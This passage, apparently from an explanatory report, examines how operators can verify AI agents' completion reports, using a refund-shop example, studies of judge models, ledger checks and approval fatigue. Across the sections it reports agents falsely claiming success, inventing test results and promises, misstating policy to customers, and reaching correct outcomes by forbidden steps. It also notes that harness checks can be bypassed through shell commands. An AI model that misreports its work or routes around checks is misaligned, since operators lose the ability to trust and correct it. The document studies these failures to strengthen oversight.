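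A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 correct runs. It did worse when it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, so the instruction to check each step also helped.

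That judge was much less reliable at checking the reply itself. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, and the judge caught only 18% of these promises. A judge can therefore check an agent's work carefully and still miss a false sentence in its report. The faults were also artificial, and 100 correct runs are too few to rule out that the judge wrongly flags 3.6% of correct runs. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had faults, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

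The studies also asked their judges different questions. Yang and colleagues asked whether the transcript supports a claim, and they left out claims that couldn't be settled from the records, so the judge always had enough evidence to reach the right answer. Advani's judges had to decide whether the final records were correct, which can depend on rules or details that are easy to miss in the transcript. But they also did poorly when given the list of correct actions, so the harder question can't be the whole explanation.

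**The source of the labels** probably favours FaithDetector. A program produced Advani's labels, but Yang and colleagues decided which claims were unfaithful by reading the same transcripts that FaithDetector read, and they had also developed its categories. They warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. If they and the detector miss the same false claim, passing it counts as a correct result for the detector.

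Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributes. Testing GPT-6 Astra on Advani's 295 runs, with time to search each transcript, would show how much comes from the newer model and its way of working. Until someone does that, FaithDetector's 93% is evidence that a strong model can compare a report with a transcript, but the shop can't use it to predict how many missing refunds the model would catch.

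### When the measure of success is hidden

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested a judge on one task where it could see the measure of success and another where it couldn't. In the second task, an agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many artificial visitors would sign up, based on page size, text length, the number of steps and whether there was a clear button. The agent had no access to the simulator.

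An edit stayed on the site only if an evaluator accepted it. The researchers compared three evaluators: the agent's own claim, a stronger model acting as a judge, and the simulator's result. The judge read the complete files, the latest changes and its earlier verdicts. The researchers instructed it to reject edits by default and warned it that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. Each evaluator handled 18 edits, in three runs of six.

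The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 edits, so trusting its claims meant accepting every edit, including the 30 (56%) that brought no gain. The judge accepted nine edits, but only five increased sign-ups and the other four reduced them, a false-progress rate of 0.44. It also rejected three of the eight edits that would have helped. In one case it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but sign-ups fell by 23.

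In the visible version, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge's rate of false progress was 0.00, and it accepted every edit that made real progress. When edits were accepted on the agent's own claims, half of them still achieved nothing.

| Evaluator | Accepted edits with no gain, measure hidden | Accepted edits with no gain, measure visible |
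|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The stronger judge | 0.44 | 0.00 |

A judge can also fail on a visible measure if the software gives it only part of the evidence. An earlier version of the experiment cut the judge's input short, and its failure rate on the visible task was 0.17. The rate fell to zero after the researchers supplied the full files, the changes and the earlier verdicts.

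The hidden task was partly set up for the judge to fail, because the researchers chose the simulator's formula and the judge had no way to know it. Park and Choi respond that changes that look plausible to experts often fail in real experiments too. That makes the direction of the result believable, but the 0.44 figure is a share of only nine accepted edits and depends on the formula. Park and Choi also changed their definition of false progress after registering it. The original definition covered only edits with exactly no effect, and under it all three evaluators would have scored zero on the hidden task.

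The simulator wasn't always a better guide than the judge. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator recorded seven more sign-ups. The judge rejected the edit because it would only add unverified accounts, and many website owners would consider rejecting it the better decision.

### Linking claims to evidence

A second model can also help a person check a report without giving a verdict itself. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside a coding session and turns the session's records into a map. A reviewer can start from a claim in the report and follow links back to the evidence for it.

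The map has three layers. The lowest contains the original messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary software copies without interpreting them. A model groups these records into pieces of evidence, such as a command together with its output, and then groups the evidence into phases, such as inspecting the data or testing the result. It also labels the links, such as "produces" between a command and the file it created, "checked by" between a change and its test, and "supports" between evidence and a claim.

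In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with networks. Its final status mentioned one passing test run, but the map showed two rounds of testing. The first covered the function's main behaviour. The agent then noticed a problem with missing points in the network, fixed it and added a test for that case. A reviewer could use the map to see which test supported which part of the function, and whether any part had no test.

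Kim and colleagues present two such examples but don't measure whether the map helps reviewers find more errors or work faster. The model that draws the map can also make mistakes, such as linking a claim to a test that doesn't cover it. Kim and colleagues describe the map as an aid and keep the original records one click away so that reviewers can check the links. For an important claim, the reviewer should open the record, because another model chose the label "supports" and may be wrong.

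### What the judge can't see

Some developers give the judge tools, so that it isn't limited to what the agent's transcript contains. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 runs that involved web searches, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and document tasks, the judge could inspect a recreation of the final state. Across the benchmark, judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on F1 than judges without them, but still averaged only 0.72. A judge with access to the right database still has to decide what to look up and recognize when it has enough evidence.

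For some claims, the judge also has to repeat part of the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives judges of research agents a command line, because they can find some errors, such as a result in the wrong unit, only by recalculating the number.

A judge should also be able to mark a claim as unresolved. A judge that can answer only "true" or "false" has to label unresolved claims as one or the other, so the operator can't tell which claims still need checking. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts an agent's claims, runs checks on them and records what it couldn't resolve. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, the system was more accurate than the strongest competing model-based verifier in the study.

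An operator can also measure the share of defects a judge misses and use it to estimate the true defect rate. For example, if a judge catches one in five defects and correctly flags 2% of runs, about 10% of runs are defective. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an agent that handles transactions for real users, recommends this correction.

In the refund shop, a second model with the transcript can catch a wrong refund amount or an address check that the agent invented. But no model, however strong, can detect from the transcript that the payment service later rejected the refund. The second model can only mark the claim that the refund went through as unresolved, and someone has to check the ledger.

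## What does checking the underlying facts involve?

An employee of the shop can look up a single refund in the payment service's ledger. To check refunds routinely, the shop has to decide in advance what to look for and where. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, write down what has to be true if the agent succeeds.
2. Turn each condition into a question about the end state.
3. Read the answer from the system that holds the fact, not from the agent.
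4. Keep the check out of the agent's reach.
5. Record each answer as true, false or "could not check".

### From conditions to answers

Wang (2026), in *Verified loops*, a post from the password-manager company 1Password, gives an example of why the conditions should be set first. An agent has to draft release notes for a new version of a program with 1,247 code changes, but the service it queries returns only the first 1,000. The agent has no way to know that 247 are missing, so it writes a clear draft that accounts for every change it received. A reviewer who starts from the draft sees nothing wrong. In Wang's design, a person has already set the condition that the number of changes the agent received must match the number in the code's history. A program compares 1,000 with 1,247, finds that they don't match, and so the agent doesn't get permission to submit its draft.

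The conditions must also be specific. Anthropic recommends writing tasks so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the test checks only one folder, an agent can do the work and still fail.

Each question should be about the result itself rather than a sign of it. The forged success response in the browser study would have passed a test that looked only for a confirmation.

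Some checks should cover what the agent was supposed to leave alone. Banerjee's article for the software company Salesforce, *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, describes an agent that refunds the right invoice but also changes another customer's record. In an example from Microsoft, a program computes a fingerprint of the whole booking database after the run and compares it with the fingerprint of the expected database, so any stray change causes a mismatch. On a live system, other customers keep placing orders, so the shop can't know the expected fingerprint in advance. It can instead list everything the agent's account changed during the run.

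Records that an agent can write to are weaker evidence than records it can't.

The agent also shouldn't control the check. In Wang's design, the agent can propose work but can't write the evidence, judge its own result or grant itself permission. The software also records who approved any change to the conditions. Wang points out that this separation fails if the agent can reach the same system another way, such as through a direct shell command.

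The shop needs "could not check" as a separate result for cases such as an offline ledger. If the shop records an unchecked refund as done, the customer may never get the money, and if it records the refund as failed, the agent may pay the customer twice.

### The refund, fact by fact

Suppose the customer wants a full refund for order 1182, which cost $52 plus $8 for shipping. The shop could write these tests before the agent starts.

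| Fact | Where to read it | Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is for the right order | The customer's request and the payment service's ledger | The order numbers match | The agent picked the customer's older order |
| The amount is right | The shop's order record and the ledger | The refund is $60 | The agent left out the shipping charge |
| There is only one refund | The ledger | A search by order number finds exactly one refund | The agent tried again after a time-out, and both requests went through |
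| The payment service completed the refund | The ledger, read once after the run and again the next day | The status is "completed" both times | The service took the request and rejected it later |
| The email went to the right address | The mail service's log and the customer's account | The addresses match | The agent used an outdated address |
| The email arrived | The mail service's delivery record | The customer's mail server accepted the message and didn't return it | The shop's mail service accepted the message, but it bounced |
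| Nothing else changed | The ledger and the order database | The agent's account changed no other order | The agent also refunded another customer |

The agent reports "All handled." The ledger shows two completed refunds of $60, so it is false that there was only one refund. The delivery record shows only that the shop's mail service accepted the email for sending, so the answer to whether it arrived is "could not check".

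The shop can combine the answers with one rule. The task is done if every answer is true, not done if any answer is false, and still open if none is false but some are missing. Here the shop has to recover $60 and check the delivery record again later.

The program has to search by order number, which comes from the shop's own records. If it looked up only the reference number that the agent supplied, it would find one valid refund and miss the duplicate.

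This list still leaves gaps. If the customer has two recent orders and wrote only "please refund my order", no database shows which order they meant, and the shop has to ask. A delivered email may also go to spam, so the delivery record can't confirm that the customer knows about the refund.

### Successful actions in a failed task

The end-to-end argument suggests that an operator who checks each action as the agent performs it still needs a final check, and an experiment with robots supports this.

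*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated tasks, such as building a toy house from a picture or inserting a graphics card. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. A separate program scored the result, and the agent never saw the score.

Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of the runs it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The published figures imply that Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of its runs and that 74% of its claims of completion were true. The corresponding figures for Codex are about 72% and 78%. The robot was therefore only a few percentage points more likely to have done the task in runs where the agent claimed completion than in all runs.

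The failures were often visible. On 23 of the tasks, the researchers showed a model only the final camera images that the agent had already received, and it recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the reviewer was the same model that had made the claims, but it didn't see the history of the run. Both agents made most of these claims without taking another look at the scene. The detection rates cover only false claims, so a model that called every task a failure would score 100%. A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it rejects finished tasks.

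Bai and colleagues then added automatic checks after each attempt to grasp or place an object. The checks matched human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. One version of the software reported failed actions to the agent, and another also retried them. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs | Failed runs that the agent declared complete |
|---|---|---|---|
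| No check on actions | 44 of 60 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Software reports failed actions | 44 of 60 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Software reports and retries them | 40 of 60 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The agent declared a smaller share of its failed runs complete, but the number of false claims hardly changed. With retries, it made one more false claim than with no check, because more runs failed. The retries recovered a failed grasp in only 2 of 32 attempts. With 60 runs per version, chance could explain differences this small, but the results don't suggest that checking actions solves the problem.

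A task can fail even if every action in it succeeds. Using a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the distance between them and wrongly declared the task complete. Each placement could have passed its own check. Similarly, both refund requests succeeded, but the customer got too much money.

### Finished tasks that an agent doesn't report

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored whether agents completed a task separately from whether they declared it complete. The agents worked in simulated homes on tasks such as finding an object or switching something on. They saw only what was in front of them and received no signal that an action had worked. They were supposed to end each run with a report, such as "success" or "off", and a program compared that report with the true state of the simulation.

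The models Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks (40.4% and 39.9%). But Doubao completed the task and reported it correctly in 37.1% of runs, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 runs in which InternVL reached the goal, it ran out of steps without reporting anything, mostly because it kept moving around.

An agent can also complete a task without recognizing that it has, and like a false success, this can cost an operator money. For example, a refund agent might issue the same refund twice. Searching the ledger before trying again would prevent this.

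Other models often reported success falsely, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. Across the ten models the researchers examined most closely, 65–88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The agent may have misjudged what it saw or used the report to end the run, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Chen and colleagues also told agents after each action whether an object was out of reach or something blocked the path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already reported fairly well, completed 13.9 percentage points more tasks and correctly reported nearly all of the gain. GPT-5.4 completed 4.5 points more but still gave false reports in over half of its runs. As in the robot study, feedback on actions helped some agents do more of the work without reliably improving their reports. The homes were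 simulated, and some of these models are now old. Requiring a report may also have caused errors that wouldn't occur if an agent could stop without one.

### How developers build checks into their tools

In a practice guide for software teams, Anthropic recommends that Claude first write a test that reproduces the bug and run it to confirm that it fails for the expected reason. The team saves the test, and Claude then changes the code without being able to edit the test. If the test now passes, Anthropic calls that "proof the bug is gone", though it shows only that the code handles the case in the test. Because the agent wrote the test, someone should confirm that it matches the problem the user reported.

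The guide also tells teams to instruct Claude to run the tests before reporting a task complete and to paste the output. Pasted output is still part of the agent's message, and agents have invented test results before. An operator who needs to be sure can read the output in the tool's own log or rerun the tests.

Developers can also stop an agent from finishing when a check fails. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a "Stop" hook, a check that the harness runs whenever the agent finishes a response. If the check fails, the harness sends the reason to the agent, which keeps working. The check can be an ordinary program or a yes-or-no question to a model. In an experimental version, a subagent can read files and use other tools before it decides. Anthropic recommends the subagent over the single question when the decision depends on the state of the code, but it recommends ordinary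 programs for production work.

The details of a hook can decide whether it works:

- A program blocks an action by ending with the exit code 2. If it crashes with a different error code, the harness shows an error and lets the action go ahead. A check that couldn't run then has the same effect as one that passed, so the developer has to write the program to return 2 whenever it can't get an answer.
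- Anthropic's example of a hook that protects files covers the agent's editing tools, but the agent can also change a file with a shell command. To catch those changes, the developer has to monitor shell commands too, or scan all the files after each turn.
- A Stop hook also runs when the agent has only paused to ask a question. Anthropic lists a separate event for the moment when a task is being marked as completed, which is closer to what an operator wants to check.

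There is little evidence on how much these methods reduce false reports. Anthropic's practice guide suggests measuring how many changes pass the automated tests the first time and how long reviews take, but gives no results. Wang reports that 1Password's developers resolved more than 70% of the problems raised by its automated code reviewer before the security team looked at the code. As Wang acknowledges, this figure doesn't show how many problems the reviewer missed. It also measures code quality rather than the accuracy of completion reports. The release-notes example was constructed, so it shows that the check can catch one known fault but not how often such faults occur. The CAD experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues is better evidence, because a rule in the harness about when an agent could claim to be done made those claims much more accurate.

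### What a passed test can miss

A test checks only the conditions that someone wrote into it. If the shop's program checks only whether a $60 refund exists for order 1182, the check passes even when there are two.

A test can also be too strict. Requiring exactly one refund would reject an agent that returned $52 and $8 separately, even though the customer received the right amount. Microsoft similarly warns that tests prescribing the agent's path can reject valid solutions. The shop could instead check that the completed refunds for the order total $60, which would accept the split refund and still catch the duplicate.

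A pass also covers only the run that the shop checked. Banerjee notes that one run of an agent can issue a refund while another, with the same code and prompt, reports a refund it never issued. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs gets ten in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

An agent can also break the rules and still reach the correct end state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Advani used. GPT-5 then judged each run on six points, including whether the agent had followed company policy, described that policy correctly and done what it told the customer it had done. They counted a success as corrupt if the agent failed on any of the six.

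| Model | Retail: success on the benchmark | Retail: success with no violation | Airline: success on the benchmark | Airline: success with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure, but lower once violations were counted.

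That range includes more than the successes that agents reached by forbidden steps. When Cao and colleagues reviewed the airline cases by hand, actions that broke policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the other violations were false statements to the customer about the rules, the data or what the agent had done. The count also treats a small misstatement the same as a serious breach. The hand review confirmed about 94–95% of the 131 cases that the judge had flagged, but it couldn't show how many violations the judge had missed in other runs.

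The shop's ledger wouldn't show most of these violations. If the shop requires customers to confirm any refund first, it has to compare the time of the confirmation in the chat log with the time of the refund. Some benchmarks now include such checks. *CXBench* (2026), which covers customer service in regulated businesses, scores the process separately from the outcome and uses programs to check whether the agent took steps in the right order and had the authority to take them.

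Rules can also be too vague to test. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a later study of tau2-bench, found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depended on rules with more than one defensible reading. One rule prohibits changes to flights on the cheapest tickets, and another lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin. The policy doesn't settle whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents tried this and others refused, but the benchmark accepted only one answer. Agents succeeded in 37% of runs on these seven tasks, compared with 51% on the rest.

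The retail rules had gaps too, but these caused no failures because the software rejected the disputed actions. Cao suggests that this works when the rules are simple enough to build into the tools, though two sets of tasks aren't enough to establish it. He recommends clarifying the airline policy where it is unclear, because fixing the expected answer task by task can produce contradictions. The benchmark's maintainers fixed answers task by task in a later version and ended up permitting the upgrade in one task and refusing it in another.

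### Work with no single fact to read

Some tasks, such as writing a market analysis, can't be checked against a single record. Experts may disagree about whether the analysis is thorough, and its sources may change after the agent has read them. Anthropic recommends splitting the judgement into smaller questions, such as whether the retrieved sources support each claim, whether the analysis includes the key facts and whether its sources are authoritative. If the analysis gives a company's revenue for a particular quarter, a program can compare that number with the correct one.

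Checking design work can also be split between a program and a person. A program can measure whether a bracket has the right dimensions, but a person may still have to decide whether it is a good bracket. Passing every measurable test shows the operator that the agent met those requirements, but not that the whole design is good.

Wang recommends leaving people only the decisions that no program can make yet, and giving them the evidence so they don't have to reconstruct the run. For the release notes, a program can count the 1,247 changes and trace each statement to a source. The release team still has to decide which change is important enough to come first and whether customers will understand the explanation.

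## How much should an operator check, and do people do it?

An employee might need a few minutes to look up one refund in the ledger, and most lookups will only confirm what the agent reported. The shop can decide whether lookups are worthwhile by comparing the cost of each one with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a check pays

The comparison needs four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that a report of success is false.
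- *L* is the loss if the shop accepts a false report.
- *c* is the cost of one check.
- *m* is the share of false reports that the check misses.

If the shop accepts every report, it loses *pL* per report on average. If it checks, it pays *c* and still loses *pmL* to the false reports that the check misses. Checking is cheaper when *c* + *pmL* is less than *pL*, which means

*p*(1 − *m*)*L* > *c*.

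Suppose a shop uses an agent to issue refunds, and 11% of the agent's success reports are false, as in Advani's airline tasks. Each false report means a missing refund, which costs the shop $200 in staff time, fees and lost business. A check costs $5 and misses one false report in ten. On average, each check prevents a loss of 0.11 × 0.9 × $200 = $19.80, about four times its cost. The shop loses an average of $22 per report if it never checks and $7.20, including the cost of the check, if it always does.

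Suppose the same agent also labels customer messages by topic. A missing label costs only $2, because whoever notices it can add it. With the same *p* and *m*, a $5 check prevents a loss of about 20 cents, so the shop should accept these reports unchecked. A program that did the check for a cent would be worth running once it was built. If building it costs $2,000, the program pays for itself after about 100 refunds or more than 10,000 labels.

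The shop can't use the share of reports with any unfaithful claim, such as Yang and colleagues' 37%, as *p*. *m* can also differ between types of failure. A reviewer who sees only the transcript may catch most wrong amounts but miss every late rejection. If late rejections are the expensive failures, an average *m* makes the check look better than it is.

If a check wrongly rejects 2% of true reports and each false alarm leads to a second $60 refund, false alarms add 0.89 × 0.02 × $60, or about $1.07, to the cost of each check.

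### What makes a false report expensive

The loss usually grows until someone finds the error. A customer still waiting for a refund may complain and later dispute the charge with their bank.

*L* grows faster when other work depends on the result. If a false report costs $20 to fix immediately and each later task that relied on it costs $15 to redo, *L* rises from $20 to $200 after 12 such tasks. With the same *p*, *m* and *c*, a check pays only if *L* is above about $50, so in this example it is worth making when at least three later tasks will rely on the result.

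An irreversible step can raise *L* all at once. If an agent falsely reports that it copied the shop's records to new storage, the shop can rerun the copy while it still has the originals, but it may lose the records once it deletes them. The shop should therefore check the copy just before deleting the originals. A later check can't bring the records back, so *L* should include only the harm that the check can still prevent.

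In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. But a task can involve many calls. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action. Real calls aren't independent, so the true share would differ, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

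Some teams set a rule for each kind of claim instead of estimating losses. *Agent Trust Boundaries*, inference-sim's standard for contributors to a software project, requires no verification of search results or build output. It requires tests after code edits and independent evaluation of claims such as "all done" or "0 issues found".

The standard lists the failures that led to these rules. In one, a reviewing agent reported no critical or important issues in work that had 3 critical and 18 important ones, and the team lead accepted this without reading the review. In another, a subagent said it had updated every place in the code that created a certain data structure, but it had missed two. The standard now requires a text search after such a claim, which takes almost no effort.

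### What a clean sample shows

If the shop doesn't know *p*, it can check a random sample of success reports. If none of the *n* reports in the sample is false, the 95% upper bound on the false rate is about 3/*n*.

The bound is the highest false rate at which a random sample would still have a 5% chance of containing no false reports. If a share *p* of reports is false, the chance that *n* random reports are all true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

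With 30 clean checks, the bound is 3/30, or 10%. That is too high for the shop to stop checking, because a $5 check on refunds pays for itself whenever *p* is above 2.8%. With 300 clean checks, the bound is 1%. A check then prevents an average loss of at most $1.80, less than its $5 cost, so the shop can stop checking every refund. About 108 clean checks would bring the bound down to 2.8%.

For refunds where a false report would cost $2,000, the threshold is a tenth as high, so the shop would need about 1,080 clean checks. It might check every large refund and only a sample of the small ones.

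The calculation assumes that the shop picks reports at random and that the check catches every false report. If the check misses a tenth of false reports, the bound after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to 1.1%. If the check misses none but the shop finds one false report among the 300, the bound is about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the conditions that produced the sample. The false rate depends on how often the agent succeeds and how often it claims success after failing, and a new model, harness or kind of task can change both. In the CAD experiment, a stricter rule about when an agent could say "done" was associated with a fall in false claims from 32% to 4%. A sample of full refunds is weak evidence about partial ones, which require the agent to work out an amount.

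An agent's behavior may change without the operator knowing, as happened when programming issues at Anthropic altered how Claude Code behaved, so the shop should keep checking a small sample. If it checks one report in 20 and the share of false reports rises to 10%, it will receive about 200 reports before it catches a false one, and will have accepted about 19 other false ones by then. After a change it knows about, such as a new model, it should check every report again until it has a new clean sample.

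### How people supervise agents

By this reasoning, operators should check most where a mistake would do the most harm. In practice, supervision seems to depend more on the person than on the kind of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained 2.1%, leaving about 70% explained by neither.

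For six of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving an agent's requests without close review more often than other developers did.

Forty-one percent of the developers often saw agents claim a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements and 56% inspected the changes line by line or file by file. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent did. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

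Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could explain that difference. The figures are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be reasonable.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects. Some followed the agent's reasoning and commands as it worked. Others left it running while they planned another task or, in one case, watched YouTube. The developers mostly assessed the finished work, often in several ways. One first checked how many tests passed and then tried the feature by hand. The developers knew researchers were watching, so they may have been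 more careful than usual.

Logs of real sessions suggest that some faults get past this kind of review. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. A security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code written almost entirely by the agent. The agent's code may have suited these developers better, or they may have looked at it less closely. They objected to the agent's work about equally often in both kinds of session, so they weren't accepting everything.

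Experienced Claude Code users skip individual approvals about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still supervising. Some may skip approvals because they never liked the default setting and changed it. But approvals and interruptions both happen before the agent reports that it is done, so neither measures how often users check that report.

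Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Even careful users would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it in 143 sessions (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

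Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers weren't risking projects of their own, and a dangerous command isn't the same as a false report. But if the shop's employees were as inattentive as the testers, *m* would be 0.864 instead of 0.1. A $5 check on a refund would then prevent an average loss of only $2.99, so it would no longer be worth its cost.

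### Why attention fades

Repetition is part of the reason people don't check carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Research that predates AI agents points to a similar problem with automation. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people who monitor automated systems. It attributes complacency to people shifting their attention from a system that seems reliable to competing tasks. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Wu and colleagues cite, argued in 1983 that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain.

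This means *m* can rise as *p* falls. If 11% of reports are false, an employee who checks them all will see a false one about every nine reports. At 1%, there are on average 99 true reports for each false one, and the employee may stop expecting to find anything. A program that reads the ledger doesn't lose attention. If a person has to check, the shop can occasionally insert a report it knows is false and record whether the employee notices, to estimate *m*.

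Knowing about the risks may not make people check much more. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier reliance on agents could still explain both the knowledge and the lack of close review, so the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

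Experiencing a failure doesn't necessarily make people warier either. In Mittal and colleagues' study, participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again than those who had only read about it. They also thought it was easier to notice, so some may have learned to deal with it. One participant now always reviews the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

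### Should an agent be trusted like a colleague?

Checking everything can cancel out the time saved by delegating. If an employee needs six minutes to issue a refund and five to check one, the agent saves only a minute. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

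People also routinely accept unverified reports from colleagues. A manager who hears an employee say "I've refunded them" seldom checks the ledger, even though human reports can be false too. In the Copenhagen operating theatres, the video showed no matching check for about half of the ticked checklist items. An operator who has checked hundreds of an agent's refunds and found them all correct has the same kind of reason to trust the agent as a manager has to trust an experienced employee.

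But an agent's track record can become outdated faster than an employee's, because an update can change the agent overnight. Its honesty may also carry over less predictably between similar tasks. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was candid about missing documents but usually not about a missing download tool. A manager would be surprised to see that inconsistency in an employee.

An agent may also be less likely than a person to ask for help. One Reddit user complained that GitHub Copilot doesn't stop to ask when a human developer would. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic found a much higher share, and more questions on complex tasks, so it isn't clear how large this difference is.

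An employee also has a reputation to protect and may have to explain a false report later. An agent faces no comparable consequences, and the operator has to answer for the result. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

Ten copies of an agent may all make the same mistake, whereas ten employees will tend to make different ones. A repeated mistake does more harm, but a random sample of the work is also more likely to reveal it.

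Agents are easier to check than employees in that the shop can compare every report with the ledger without causing offence, while an employee may take offence if a manager asks for proof of every refund. Companies still verify people's work when the stakes are high, for example by requiring a second signature on a large payment. If the shop requires a second signature when an employee refunds $2,000, it has no good reason to drop that requirement for an agent.
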